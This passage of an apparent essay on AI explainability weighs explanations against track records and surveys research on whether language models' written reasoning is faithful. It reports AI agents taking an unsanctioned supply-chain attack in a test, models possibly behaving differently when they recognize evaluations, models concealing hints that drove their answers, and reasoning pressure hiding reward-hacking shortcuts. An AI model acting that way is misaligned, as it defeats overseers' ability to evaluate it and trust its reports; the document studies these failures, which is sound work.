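A skeptic can accept all this and reply that the warrant came from the test, which the explanation only suggested. Ferrario and Loi take a similar view of explanations that developers use for debugging. The explanations may lead to a better system, but its measured reliability is then what justifies trust, and the physician who uses it need not care how the developers found the bugs. This is a good reply wherever people have run the test. However, nobody can test every pattern that an explanation might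 suggest, and a user often has to decide about a case before anyone has tested the relevant pattern. If the source of the explanation has usually been right about such patterns, she has some warrant for acting on the explanation in the meantime.

### What a track record takes for granted

If an explanation is worth little without outside support, so is a track record, because it covers only past cases. To extend it to new cases, people have to assume that the data are accurate and representative, that conditions will stay much the same, and that the measure captures the contract. The record alone cannot establish these assumptions, which Jacovi and colleagues find behind any evaluation. People usually defend them with knowledge of where the data came from, what the system responds to, and how the setting where they will use it differs from the test.

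Durán describes a case in which a record looked excellent and the assumptions were bad. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photos. About 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people whom the police wanted or the courts had convicted. The network sorted the faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth. It scored 0.954, which Durán takes to mean that it classified about 95% of the photos correctly. (The score is in fact the area under a ROC curve. It means that if someone picks one photo at random from each group, the network has about a 95% chance of ranking the "criminal" one higher.)

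To check that the network had not just memorized its examples, Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it. Its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photos. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals."

The labels were doubtful, since a conviction records what a court decided, and some people without one have committed crimes. The mix of photos was also unlike any population on which the police might use such a system. If a classifier flagged 95% of convicted people and 5% of everyone else, about 93% of its flags would be correct in a set like Wu and Zhang's, where about two in five faces belong to convicted people. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 have a conviction, the same classifier would flag those 95 along with 495 others, so only 16% of its flags would be correct.

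Durán mainly objects to measuring success by how well the network sorted photos, since it could do that without identifying criminals. Ptolemy's astronomy similarly predicted the positions of the planets well while misdescribing how they move. The network used no concept of crime beyond the labels and no theory of why people commit it. Durán concludes that its output, however accurate, did not justify Wu and Zhang in believing that anyone was a criminal.

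Durán presents the case as a point against transparency, since knowing which functions produced the score does not justify believing the output. But the case also counts against relying on the record. Durán rejects the classifier because he knows that it uses facial features, and knows from other sources that facial features do not make people criminals. Even this small amount of knowledge about the network's process outweighs an impressive score. If knowledge of a process can rightly lower someone's trust in a system with a good record, then the record does not make that knowledge redundant.

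A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, so the conditions were unlike ordinary use. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI examined why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on.

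If a later model took the same test and attacked nobody, it might be less inclined to attack, or it might have recognized the test and held back. In an earlier round of tests for sabotage, AISI had already given models' growing awareness of evaluations as one reason to read its results cautiously. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that a model called Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests.

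What a model writes about its situation can change how strongly its behavior counts as evidence. Suppose two models both refrain from an attack, but one writes that the scenario looks artificial. A tester has less reason to expect that model to refrain in real use, although both behaved identically. The remark doesn't fully explain why the model refrained, and it may not even be the reason, but a tester would be wrong to ignore it because she already had the behavioral result.

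### Rare but grave errors

Even a representative record may contain too few cases to reveal the errors that matter most. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called these "statistically insignificant but serious errors." In Durán's illustration, a face-recognition program used in criminal investigations identifies suspects correctly for years and then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. One mistake hardly affects the program's accuracy, but Humphreys thought it could be reason enough to stop considering the program reliable.

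Statistics support part of the worry. If a system makes no grave errors in 1,000 test cases, its true rate of grave errors could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among a million patients, that would be about 3,000 grave errors.

The Ariane 5 rocket shows how software can have a good record despite such an error. On its first flight, in 1996, the rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after launch and destroyed itself. Its guidance software had tried to convert a value for horizontal velocity into a format that cannot hold numbers above 32,767, and the value was too large. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had always worked, but Ariane 5 flew differently and nobody had properly checked whether the software suited it. More Ariane 4 flights would only have improved the software's record. Someone who knew how the software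 stored the number and how fast the new rocket would move could have predicted the failure without any flights.

Durán agrees that such errors are a serious challenge, but thinks they challenge every theory of justification for algorithms. He first separates random errors from systematic ones. A random error, such as a one-time hardware glitch, is bad luck and need not count against a reliable program. He proposes running the program again under similar conditions, independently of the first run. If the same grave error recurs, it is very unlikely to have been chance.

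When a program makes systematic errors, people should look more closely at why they thought it reliable, because their reasons may hold only under certain conditions. For example, a face-recognition program that works on uncovered faces may fail when everyone wears a surgical mask. Durán says that its users should then suspend their judgment that it is reliable, as people do with their eyesight in fog, and resume it when the masks come off or somebody adapts the program.

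At other times the reasons were wrong from the start, as with the "criminal" faces. For these cases Durán adds what epistemologists call an anti-defeat clause: people may keep relying on an indicator of reliability until a better one becomes available that undermines it, and then they have to switch. A consideration may also have been missing, as when a program called NarxCare flagged one patient as a drug abuser because prescriptions for her pets were under her name. Durán thinks only human scrutiny can catch errors of this last kind, for example when physicians check a surprising result against the patient's history.

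These replies are sensible, but they don't support relying on track records alone, because they depend on knowing how the software works. When a reviewer pointed out that nobody can simply rerun a rocket launch, Durán answered that Ariane 5 was a case where people relied on the wrong indicator. Someone has to find out what went wrong inside the software to know that. Similarly, people can tell which changes in conditions matter for the face-recognition program only if they know it relies on parts of the face that a mask covers. Durán can accept this because his reliability indicators always included more than past performance, but a skeptic who wants to reduce all trust to observed behavior can't use his replies as freely.

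### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The best case for relying on a record alone comes from medicine. Physicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabilizer for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Clinical trials and long experience justify these treatments, and few patients would refuse them because they lack an explanation.

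Explanations have also done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed this was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because more people developed cancer and died among those taking the supplements than among those who weren't. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though most had a plausible explanation for why they should work.

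Some medical ethicists infer that hospitals should judge AI systems as they judge drugs. If an opaque system is more accurate than a transparent one, choosing the transparent one will lead to avoidable deaths, and a plausible account of its reasoning hardly makes up for them. Physicians often cannot say exactly how they reached a judgment either, such as when they decide that a treatment will suit a frail patient even though the trials included nobody like him.

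This argument works against anyone who would let a good explanation outweigh a bad record. It works less well against someone who wants both, because physicians use what they know about mechanisms to decide how far a trial's results extend. For example, nobody is sure how lithium steadies mood, but physicians know that the kidneys remove it from the body. This partial knowledge lets them predict that a normal dose may poison a patient with kidney failure, even if the original trials included no such patients.

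The comparison with drugs also makes AI systems look more predictable than they are. A tablet on the ward contains the same compound as the tablet in the trial, but a company may update a model after the hospital has tested it. Drug researchers try not to let patients know whether they are receiving the drug or a placebo, because patients can react to being in a trial, but the researchers don't have to worry that the tablet will react too. Evaluators of AI systems lose that assurance when a model detects that it is being tested.

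The "mechanism" differs in these two cases. For a drug, it is what happens in the patient's body, and an explanation of a model's answer may reveal nothing about that. A network can use a blood test to predict heart disease without anyone learning how the two are related. But to decide whether the network's record will extend to a new group of patients, a hospital needs to know about the network, especially whether it relies on things that differ in that group.

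### Why a patient might trust a doubting physician

Ferrario and Loi give a more exact account of when explanations justify trust. To them, trust is willingness to rely on something with little or no monitoring. By their definition, explanations foster trust in a system if and only if they help justify the belief that the system is trustworthy, and that belief leads people to monitor it less.

They doubt that explanations can do this for a physician who uses an AI system. Developers can measure the system's reliability without explanations, and a system that has succeeded on many varied cases deserves more trust than an explainable one that has passed only a few tests. A physician who consults explanations is also checking the system's answers, which is a form of monitoring. If trust means monitoring less, consulting explanations does not show more trust.

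A patient is in a different position, because he relies on the physician and the system together. Ferrario and Loi describe a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI system about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. He hesitates to overrule the system because it is more accurate on average than physicians with his experience. But a map of the pixels that influenced its answer shows that the important ones are nowhere near the lesion, so he concludes that he should follow his own judgment. If explanations help physicians catch such errors, the patient has reason to trust the pair more. Ferrario and Loi argue that the public can trust AI partly because it can rely on some users not to trust AI completely.

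Suppose the system classifies 90% of lesions correctly and the dermatologist 80%, and their errors are independent. The system will be right and he will be wrong in 18% of cases, and the reverse will be true in 8%, so they will disagree in 26%. When they disagree, the system is right about 69% of the time, so without further information he should defer to it.

Now suppose earlier tests have shown that the map highlights pixels far from the lesion in 10% of the cases where the system is right and 60% of the cases where it is wrong, whatever the dermatologist thinks. For disagreements with such a map, the 18% shrinks to 1.8% and the 8% to 4.8%. The chance that the system is right falls to about 27%, so the dermatologist should overrule the system. He needs the earlier tests to know how much the map matters, but he can't learn from them what the map will show for this patient. The map is therefore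 not redundant, even though his trust in it depends on its record.

Ferrario and Loi would say that he has learned to doubt the system, and that his trust in it has not grown. That is true, but by the same calculation, a map centered on the lesion would have raised the chance that the system was right from 69% to about 84%. It seems artificial to count the explanation as relevant to trust only when it supports doubt. Ferrario and Loi reach their conclusion because they define trust by how little a person monitors the system. If trust is instead the belief that a system will keep its contract, together with acceptance of the risk, a well-tested explanation can justify more trust or less. The explanation still does not settle whether to act. Páez notes that even a reliable system with a clear explanation may not win a person's trust, because people differ in what they have at stake and how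 much risk they will accept.

Ferrario and Loi add a practical reason for patients to care about explanations. Developers can test an AI system on thousands of stored images, but hardly anyone has comparable data on how well a particular physician performs with it, and hospitals would probably not publish such data if they had it. Until they publish it, a physician's access to explanations may be a rough sign that the physician and the system are reliable together.

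How well highlighted distant pixels indicate an error depends on the explanations. Duede cites research showing that maps of important pixels can be fragile, and that some may be unsuitable for finding a model's errors. If the map were equally likely to highlight distant pixels whether the system was right or wrong, the chance that the system was right would stay at 69%. The dermatologist would then be overruling a more accurate system for no good reason, and the patient would be safer with a physician who never looked at the map.

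## Evidence that models misreport their reasoning

Language models' written explanations, like maps of the important pixels in an image, help people only if they are accurate often enough. Nobody can directly observe how a model reaches its answer, so researchers test its explanations indirectly. They may add a cue to the question and check whether the model mentions it, or alter the stated reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

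### Planted cues

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced a method for testing whether models report what influenced their answers. They put a biasing feature into the prompt, such as a suggested answer, or worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The models' answers shifted toward the option the feature favored, but their stated reasoning gave other grounds for the new answers and almost never mentioned the feature.

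In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) ask a model each multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a cue that favors a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the cue's influence. One question asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a cue, the model correctly answers "Mississippian." When the prompt adds that a Stanford professor favors "Hohokam," the model switches. In one response, it writes that Mississippian seems the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it simply credits the Hohokam with the temple mounds. A second language model grades the responses and passes one only if it describes the cue's effect on the answer, rather than just repeating the cue.

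When DeepSeek-R1 switched its answer, it described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary model built on the same base. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that its developers used reinforcement learning to train it to write long reasoning before answering. But no model did well on every cue. When a model changed its answer after a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", hardly any response gave the user's doubt as the reason. In some cases where a model didn't mention the cue, the cue may not have caused the switch. Models switched answers 1% to 5% of the time because of chance or small changes in wording, while the cues changed the reasoning models' answers in roughly 10% to 30% of cases.

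Chua and Evans suspect that training explains part of the gap. Developers often train ordinary models with a reward model, which scores the whole response for how much people would like it. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as the reward model, it preferred responses that hid the cue to those that admitted it. DeepSeek-R1's training, by contrast, mainly rewarded correct final answers, whatever the reasoning looked like.

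In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave reasoning models six kinds of hint and checked whether the models acknowledged the hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so readers can't take a thorough explanation as a sign of honesty.

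*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the largest study of this type, tested 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models on 498 questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in all. Every hint favored a wrong answer. One hint only moved that answer to position (A) and rarely worked, so Young left it out of the comparison. With the other five, models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases.

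Young graded these cases in two ways. In the stricter one, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other method first searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes," and used a panel of three models only if it found none.

| What the hint said about the wrong answer | Acknowledged (strict judge) | Acknowledged (phrases first) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
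| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question list it as the key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Overall, the strict judge found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of cases and the other method in 82.6%. The methods disagree most on cases involving the professor. A model can write that the professor favors B, then argue for B as though it had worked out the answer alone. That response contains the phrase but doesn't admit that the professor's opinion determined the answer.

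By the strict measure, the models' scores ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model size barely predicted the score: two models of the same size, 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a more generous definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Researchers dispute what these rates measure, but a hospital could not have guessed them from reading a few explanations.

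The models' explanations mentioned hints most often when using them amounted to cheating, and least often when the hints were ordinary social pressure. This is a problem for the physician with the heart-disease model, because she is more likely to introduce social pressure than a stolen answer. She may well mention that a senior colleague suspects angina, or ask again in a conversation where the model has already given an answer.

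### What reaches the final answer

Reasoning models produce a long thinking text and then a shorter final answer, which is often all that users read. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases from the same experiment in which a model had followed a hint, and searched the thinking text and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint. The words appeared in both parts in 32.4% of cases, only in the thinking text in 55.4%, only in the final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

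The prompt asked for exactly one option, and many of the final answers were a single letter. A bare "C" omits the hint but doesn't give a false reason for choosing C, so the results don't show that over half of the final answers were dishonest. The keyword search was also crude, since "source" or "evaluation" could count as acknowledging some hints.

Young's close reading of about 60 cases is more telling. In one, a question about diabetes and urinary catheters came with a hint favoring option D. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its thinking text that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported option B. Its final answer was nevertheless D, with the explanation that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, leaving fewer minerals to form crusts on the catheter. This mechanism appears nowhere in the thinking text. It is a post-hoc rationalization, but a reader who saw only the final answer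 would probably find it convincing. In another case, GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its thinking text that it would not say an option was false, "to avoid confusion."

Reading the thinking text would have exposed both cases, but developers can unintentionally make that text less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Language about gaming the task fell by 61% in the reasoning, while signs of such shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

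### Reasoning that does the work

An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have produced that answer. Reasoning written before the answer could have produced it, but the answer may also have been fixed before the model began writing, in which case the reasoning made no difference.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested for misreporting by interfering with the model's written reasoning. They mostly used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

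In another test, researchers inserted a mistake into the model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the inserted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%, so the written steps clearly influenced its answer.

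Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning text helps for reasons other than what it appears to say. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, which counts against the idea that the extra words only give the model more time to compute. Another model's paraphrase worked about as well as the original, which suggests the model was not hiding useful information in its choice of words. Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did, probably because the larger model could already answer many of the questions without reasoning.

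In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) examined the role of difficulty more closely. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model could then ignore the error, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. With Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, a corrupted step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school math, 22.3% on the MMLU exam questions and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

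Those figures mix different kinds of corruption, since Jia and Mu altered numbers in the math problems and inserted false statements elsewhere. They therefore also compared tasks using the same kind of corruption. Altered numbers misled the model in 3.9% of cases on grade-school math and 64.5% on hard multistep arithmetic. False statements misled it in 6.5% of cases on grade-school math. In a statistical model of all the results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of corruption for 0.8%.

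The second figure probably understates how much the content of a step matters. On the hard arithmetic, false statements misled the model in 18.6% of cases, against 64.5% for altered numbers. A step seems to guide the answer when the model needs its content, as a model doing long sums needs the running total. Difficulty also depends on the model, since Jia and Mu measured it by how often the model got such questions right. Llama-3.1-8B, which was less accurate than Gemma, followed corrupted steps more often. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 followed them much less often, perhaps because its training had taught it to check its work.

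For the physician, this means that the model's tidy reasoning about a routine patient may not have influenced its diagnosis. On a case that is hard for the model, the written steps are more likely to have influenced the diagnosis, but so are any errors in them.

She might hope to tell the important steps from the idle ones by reading. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text reveals the difference. They stopped a model's reasoning at each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. If V(s) is the chance of reaching that answer from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) is the chance once the model has added step a, the importance of the step is

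A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

It can be hard to tell from the wording of a reasoning step whether it affects the model's answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. That step had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94% because it had found a wrong sign.

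Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. For a small Qwen model solving math problems, only 1.8% of steps qualified. Other language models then rated the steps from the text alone. The best of them did better than random guessing, but its score was only about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the job did better on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. On correct solutions, only 8% to 16% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% for importance were consequential.

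These readers were language models, so the study does not show how well a physician would do. A score of zero also does not prove that a step was useless. If a model works out an intermediate result every time, writing it down does not change any probabilities, even though the answer depends on that result.

Du and colleagues applied the same measure in a cue experiment that asked a small model to judge moral disputes in which most people thought the author was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of the model's responses contained at least one consequential step. With a cue suggesting that the author was not in the wrong, only 15% did, because the answer was usually settled before the reasoning began. A response may therefore mention the cue honestly even though none of its steps affect the answer.

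Written reasoning that doesn't affect the answer can still be faithful, as Lanham and colleagues point out. A model that rules out heart disease because of the patient's age before writing anything can then accurately write that age decided it, even though that sentence came too late to influence the answer. Conversely, every written step may help determine the answer while the text omits a professor's opinion that influenced the reasoning. Corruption experiments show whether the written steps affect the answer, and cue experiments show whether the text omits something else that did.

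### People misreport their reasons too

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported similar failures in people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they asked passersby in a store to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its effect when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe what causes their judgments, so they explain them using common ideas about what would cause such judgments. Outside observers, who have the same ideas, tend to offer the same explanations.

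In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. On some trials the researchers used a magician's trick to swap in the rejected one. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had not made, and some praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

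In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted sentences in models' thinking text, such as a remark about avoiding Lincoln. The planted reasoning changed many answers, but the models usually didn't disclose its influence. When the reasoning was extreme, Qwen3-8B disclosed it in 1.0% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1% and Qwen3-235B in 17.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 35.3% when the reasoning was more plausible. This is the closest parallel in language models to the people who held the wrong photograph and treated it as their own choice.

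People still trust one another's explanations despite such findings, so one could object that it is unfair to demand more of a machine. This is a good objection to the view that a few bad results make self-explanations worthless. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people often identify the right cause, particularly when it is obvious. For example, a man who says he took an umbrella because of the rain is probably correct.

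People trust some human explanations more than others. They believe a colleague about why she took an umbrella but are more skeptical when a manager explains why he hired his nephew, because long experience with themselves and others has taught them roughly where explanations go wrong. Nobody has comparable experience with a language model that came out last month, and Young's results suggest that experience with one model transfers poorly to the next. So although humans also give unfaithful explanations, we still need to find out how often a particular model does.

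### What the errors imply

These experiments support the claim that trust in a model's explanations depends on trust in its observed behavior. When a hint decides the answer, one model may admit it nine times in ten and another four times in ten, yet their explanations may be equally convincing. Someone has to test a model to know how often it admits the hint, and test it again after the developer retrains it, because training can change what a model mentions.

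The redundancy claim gets much less support, because an unreliable explanation can still be informative. Suppose a misleading hint changes a model's answer in 30% of cases, and the model admits this 70% of the time but also wrongly reports such an influence in 2% of the other cases. If the model reports that the hint changed its answer, the chance that it did rises from 30% to about 94%. If the model doesn't report this, the chance falls to about 12%. For a model that admits the influence only 40% of the time, silence lowers the chance only to about 21%.

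This evidence is a bigger problem for the identity claim, since a model can misreport its reasoning only if there is a fact about its reasoning to misreport. Defenders of the claim can reply that when a model's explanation in the cue experiments omits the professor's influence, the explanation is wrong about behavior, because the model would have answered differently without the professor. On this view, the error is a false impression of what the model would do, which can be described without mentioning a hidden process.

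That answer fits the corruption experiments less well. When Gemma ignores a corrupted step and still solves the problem, it may have carried out the original steps internally, in which case the text it first wrote was accurate but played no part in producing the answer. Or it may have taken a shortcut that the text never described. Jia and Mu say that their test cannot distinguish these possibilities, and Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no separate way to see the model's real reasoning. Both groups therefore treat the text's accuracy as a further fact that the outputs they collected do not settle. A defender of the identity claim has to reply either that some other test of behavior would settle it, or that once all possible behavior is known, there is no further fact for the text to get right or wrong.

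## Whether tests of faithfulness measure anything but behavior

If an explanation can only be right or wrong about how a model would behave, then a test of faithfulness is a test of behavior. Most existing tests appear to fit this description, since researchers change some of the text and compare the model's outputs. They can't conclude anything about the model's reasoning from this comparison without assuming something about how reasoning and outputs are related.

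### The assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers seldom stated these assumptions, so they inferred them from the tests, without necessarily endorsing them. One, which they call the model assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method of explanation is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter used this test by training models to imitate another model's decisions while producing different explanations.

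The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions about similar inputs if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. A faithful explanation method should therefore not give very different reasons for the same diagnosis in two nearly identical patients. The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. This is why researchers delete the words an explanation marks as most important and check whether the decision changes.

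The model assumption combines two claims. The first, that models with the same reasoning process will make the same predictions apart from any randomness, is reasonable. The converse, that models with the same predictions must have the same process, is very close to the identity claim. If the converse were true, we could answer every question about a model's reasoning from a complete record of its possible outputs.

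### Same answers by different steps

Suppose two programs screen patients for heart disease. The age-first program answers "no" if the patient is under 50. Otherwise it checks cholesterol and answers "yes" only if it is high. The cholesterol-first program answers "no" if cholesterol is normal, and otherwise checks age. Both answer "yes" for patients aged 50 or over with high cholesterol and "no" for everyone else, so they agree about every possible patient.

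For a 45-year-old man with normal cholesterol, the age-first program answers without reading his cholesterol, and the cholesterol-first program answers without reading his age. "His age decided it" is therefore true only of the age-first program, even though the two programs give the same answer for every possible patient.

Neural networks can differ in much the same way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on modular addition, the kind of sum people do with a clock, where 10 o'clock plus three hours is 1 o'clock. (Their dial had 59 numbers instead of 12.) The networks they analyzed most closely both arranged the numbers in circles, but then took different steps:

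- The "Clock" network adds angles. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90, which makes 390 degrees, or one full turn plus 30. The number at 30 degrees is 1.
- The "Pizza" network finds the point halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on the same line through the center, so the line gives the answer.

The Pizza method has trouble with numbers opposite each other on the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the network cannot distinguish these pairs. Real networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

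Zhong and colleagues distinguished the networks partly by the scores they gave to the correct answers. These scores depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers in the Pizza network, but not in the Clock network. The researchers also measured how the scores responded to small changes in the internal representation of each number. The responses for the two numbers were almost identical in the Pizza network, with a similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.33 in the Clock network.

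A defender of the identity claim can correctly point out that scores are outputs too, so these networks do not behave in exactly the same way. But this objection does not apply to the two screening programs, which have no scores. She can also question how different the networks' reasoning is. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both carry out an approximate version of the same procedure, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, despite their low-level differences. Whether two systems reason alike therefore depends on how much detail counts as reasoning, and an explanation can be accurate at one level of detail while leaving another open.

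### Keeping the story straight

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that existing tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Self-consistency means that a model's answers and explanations fit together when someone alters the input or the written reasoning. The answer and the explanation may come from different processes, which might not even use the same parameters, the numerical values that a network learns in training.

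They compare the tester to a police officer questioning a suspect. A contradiction can expose a false story, but a suspect whose story is consistent may still be lying. On this view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. An officer may also need hours to find the question that exposes a lie, and researchers can take a long time to find the right question too. Systems trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another looked competent until researchers noticed that the systems could answer correctly without seeing the first sentence.

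Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It uses Shapley values, which divide credit among several contributors. To find a word's contribution to the answer, it hides different combinations of input words and records how much putting the word back changes the answer's probability. The word's Shapley value is the weighted average of these changes.

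In the screening example, the answer "no" has a score of 0 for an older patient with high cholesterol. Changing either the age to young or the cholesterol to normal raises the score to 1, and changing the other factor as well adds nothing. Each factor therefore adds 1 if changed first and 0 if changed second, so its value is the average, (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5. A prompt of *p* words has 2 to the power *p* combinations, far too many to try, so Parcalabescu and Frank use a random sample.

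The contributions then have to be put on a common scale. If φⱼ is the contribution of word j, its share is

rⱼ = φⱼ ÷ (|φ₁| + |φ₂| + … + |φₙ|).

The method also calculates these shares for every word of the explanation and averages them. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the shares for the answer and the averaged shares for the explanation. It is 1 if the shares are identical and −1 if they are exactly opposite.

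Suppose a patient's age, chest pain and heart trace have shares of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 in a model's diagnosis. If their shares in the explanation are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3, CC-SHAP is 0.93. If their shares in the explanation are instead −0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, CC-SHAP is −0.53, which suggests that the explanation came from different parts of the input than the diagnosis did.

CC-SHAP is more informative than checking whether an answer changed, but Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that it still measures self-consistency. Shapley values come from changing inputs and recording output probabilities, so both screening programs get the same values even though each reads a different factor. CC-SHAP also doesn't account for the explanation's meaning. For example, the sentences "the patient's age raises his risk" and "the patient's age lowers his risk" could depend on the same input words.

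Parcalabescu and Frank compared CC-SHAP with earlier tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 questions per task. The results varied widely. When Llama 2 7B judged whether one sentence followed from another, 65% of its explanations counted as faithful under a test that inserted words into the question, but only 1% did under a test that planted a suggested answer. Chat models tended to be more self-consistent than their base models, except in the Falcon family, and there was no clear trend with model size. Most CC-SHAP scores were between −0.2 and 0.2, far below full agreement.

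GPT-2, the weakest model, scored almost exactly 0% or 100% on every test that altered its stated reasoning or planted a suggestion, because it gave the same answer regardless. It therefore passed the tests in which a faithful model should keep its answer and failed those in which a faithful model should change it. These scores are weak evidence of whether its explanations were accurate.

Cue tests and corruption tests check for different faults, so an explanation can pass one and fail the other. The disagreement therefore doesn't prove that every test fails to measure faithfulness. But it does mean that a hospital could get almost any verdict on a model by choosing the test.

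### What a changed answer reveals

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) defend the word "faithfulness." They argue that if changing an input changes a model's output, researchers have learned that the model's reasoning process depends on that input in that context, and can check whether the explanation reflects this. Siegel and colleagues add that looking inside a model does not guarantee a better test. One method for finding knowledge in a network's internal activity often picked up unrelated features.

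Siegel and colleagues also improve on an earlier test by Pepa Atanasova and colleagues, which inserts a word into a question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. A model could pass this test every time by repeating the whole question as its explanation. A useful explanation must also leave out what did not matter, so Siegel and colleagues measure whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones.

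In one of their examples, Llama 2 70B reads that four horses are pulling a carriage and judges whether the horses are scrawny. At first it gives a 75% probability to "neutral," meaning that the text doesn't settle the matter. After the researchers insert "joyous" before "horses," it gives 94% to "contradiction," and explains that the horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny. If P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the change, the size of the effect is

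TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

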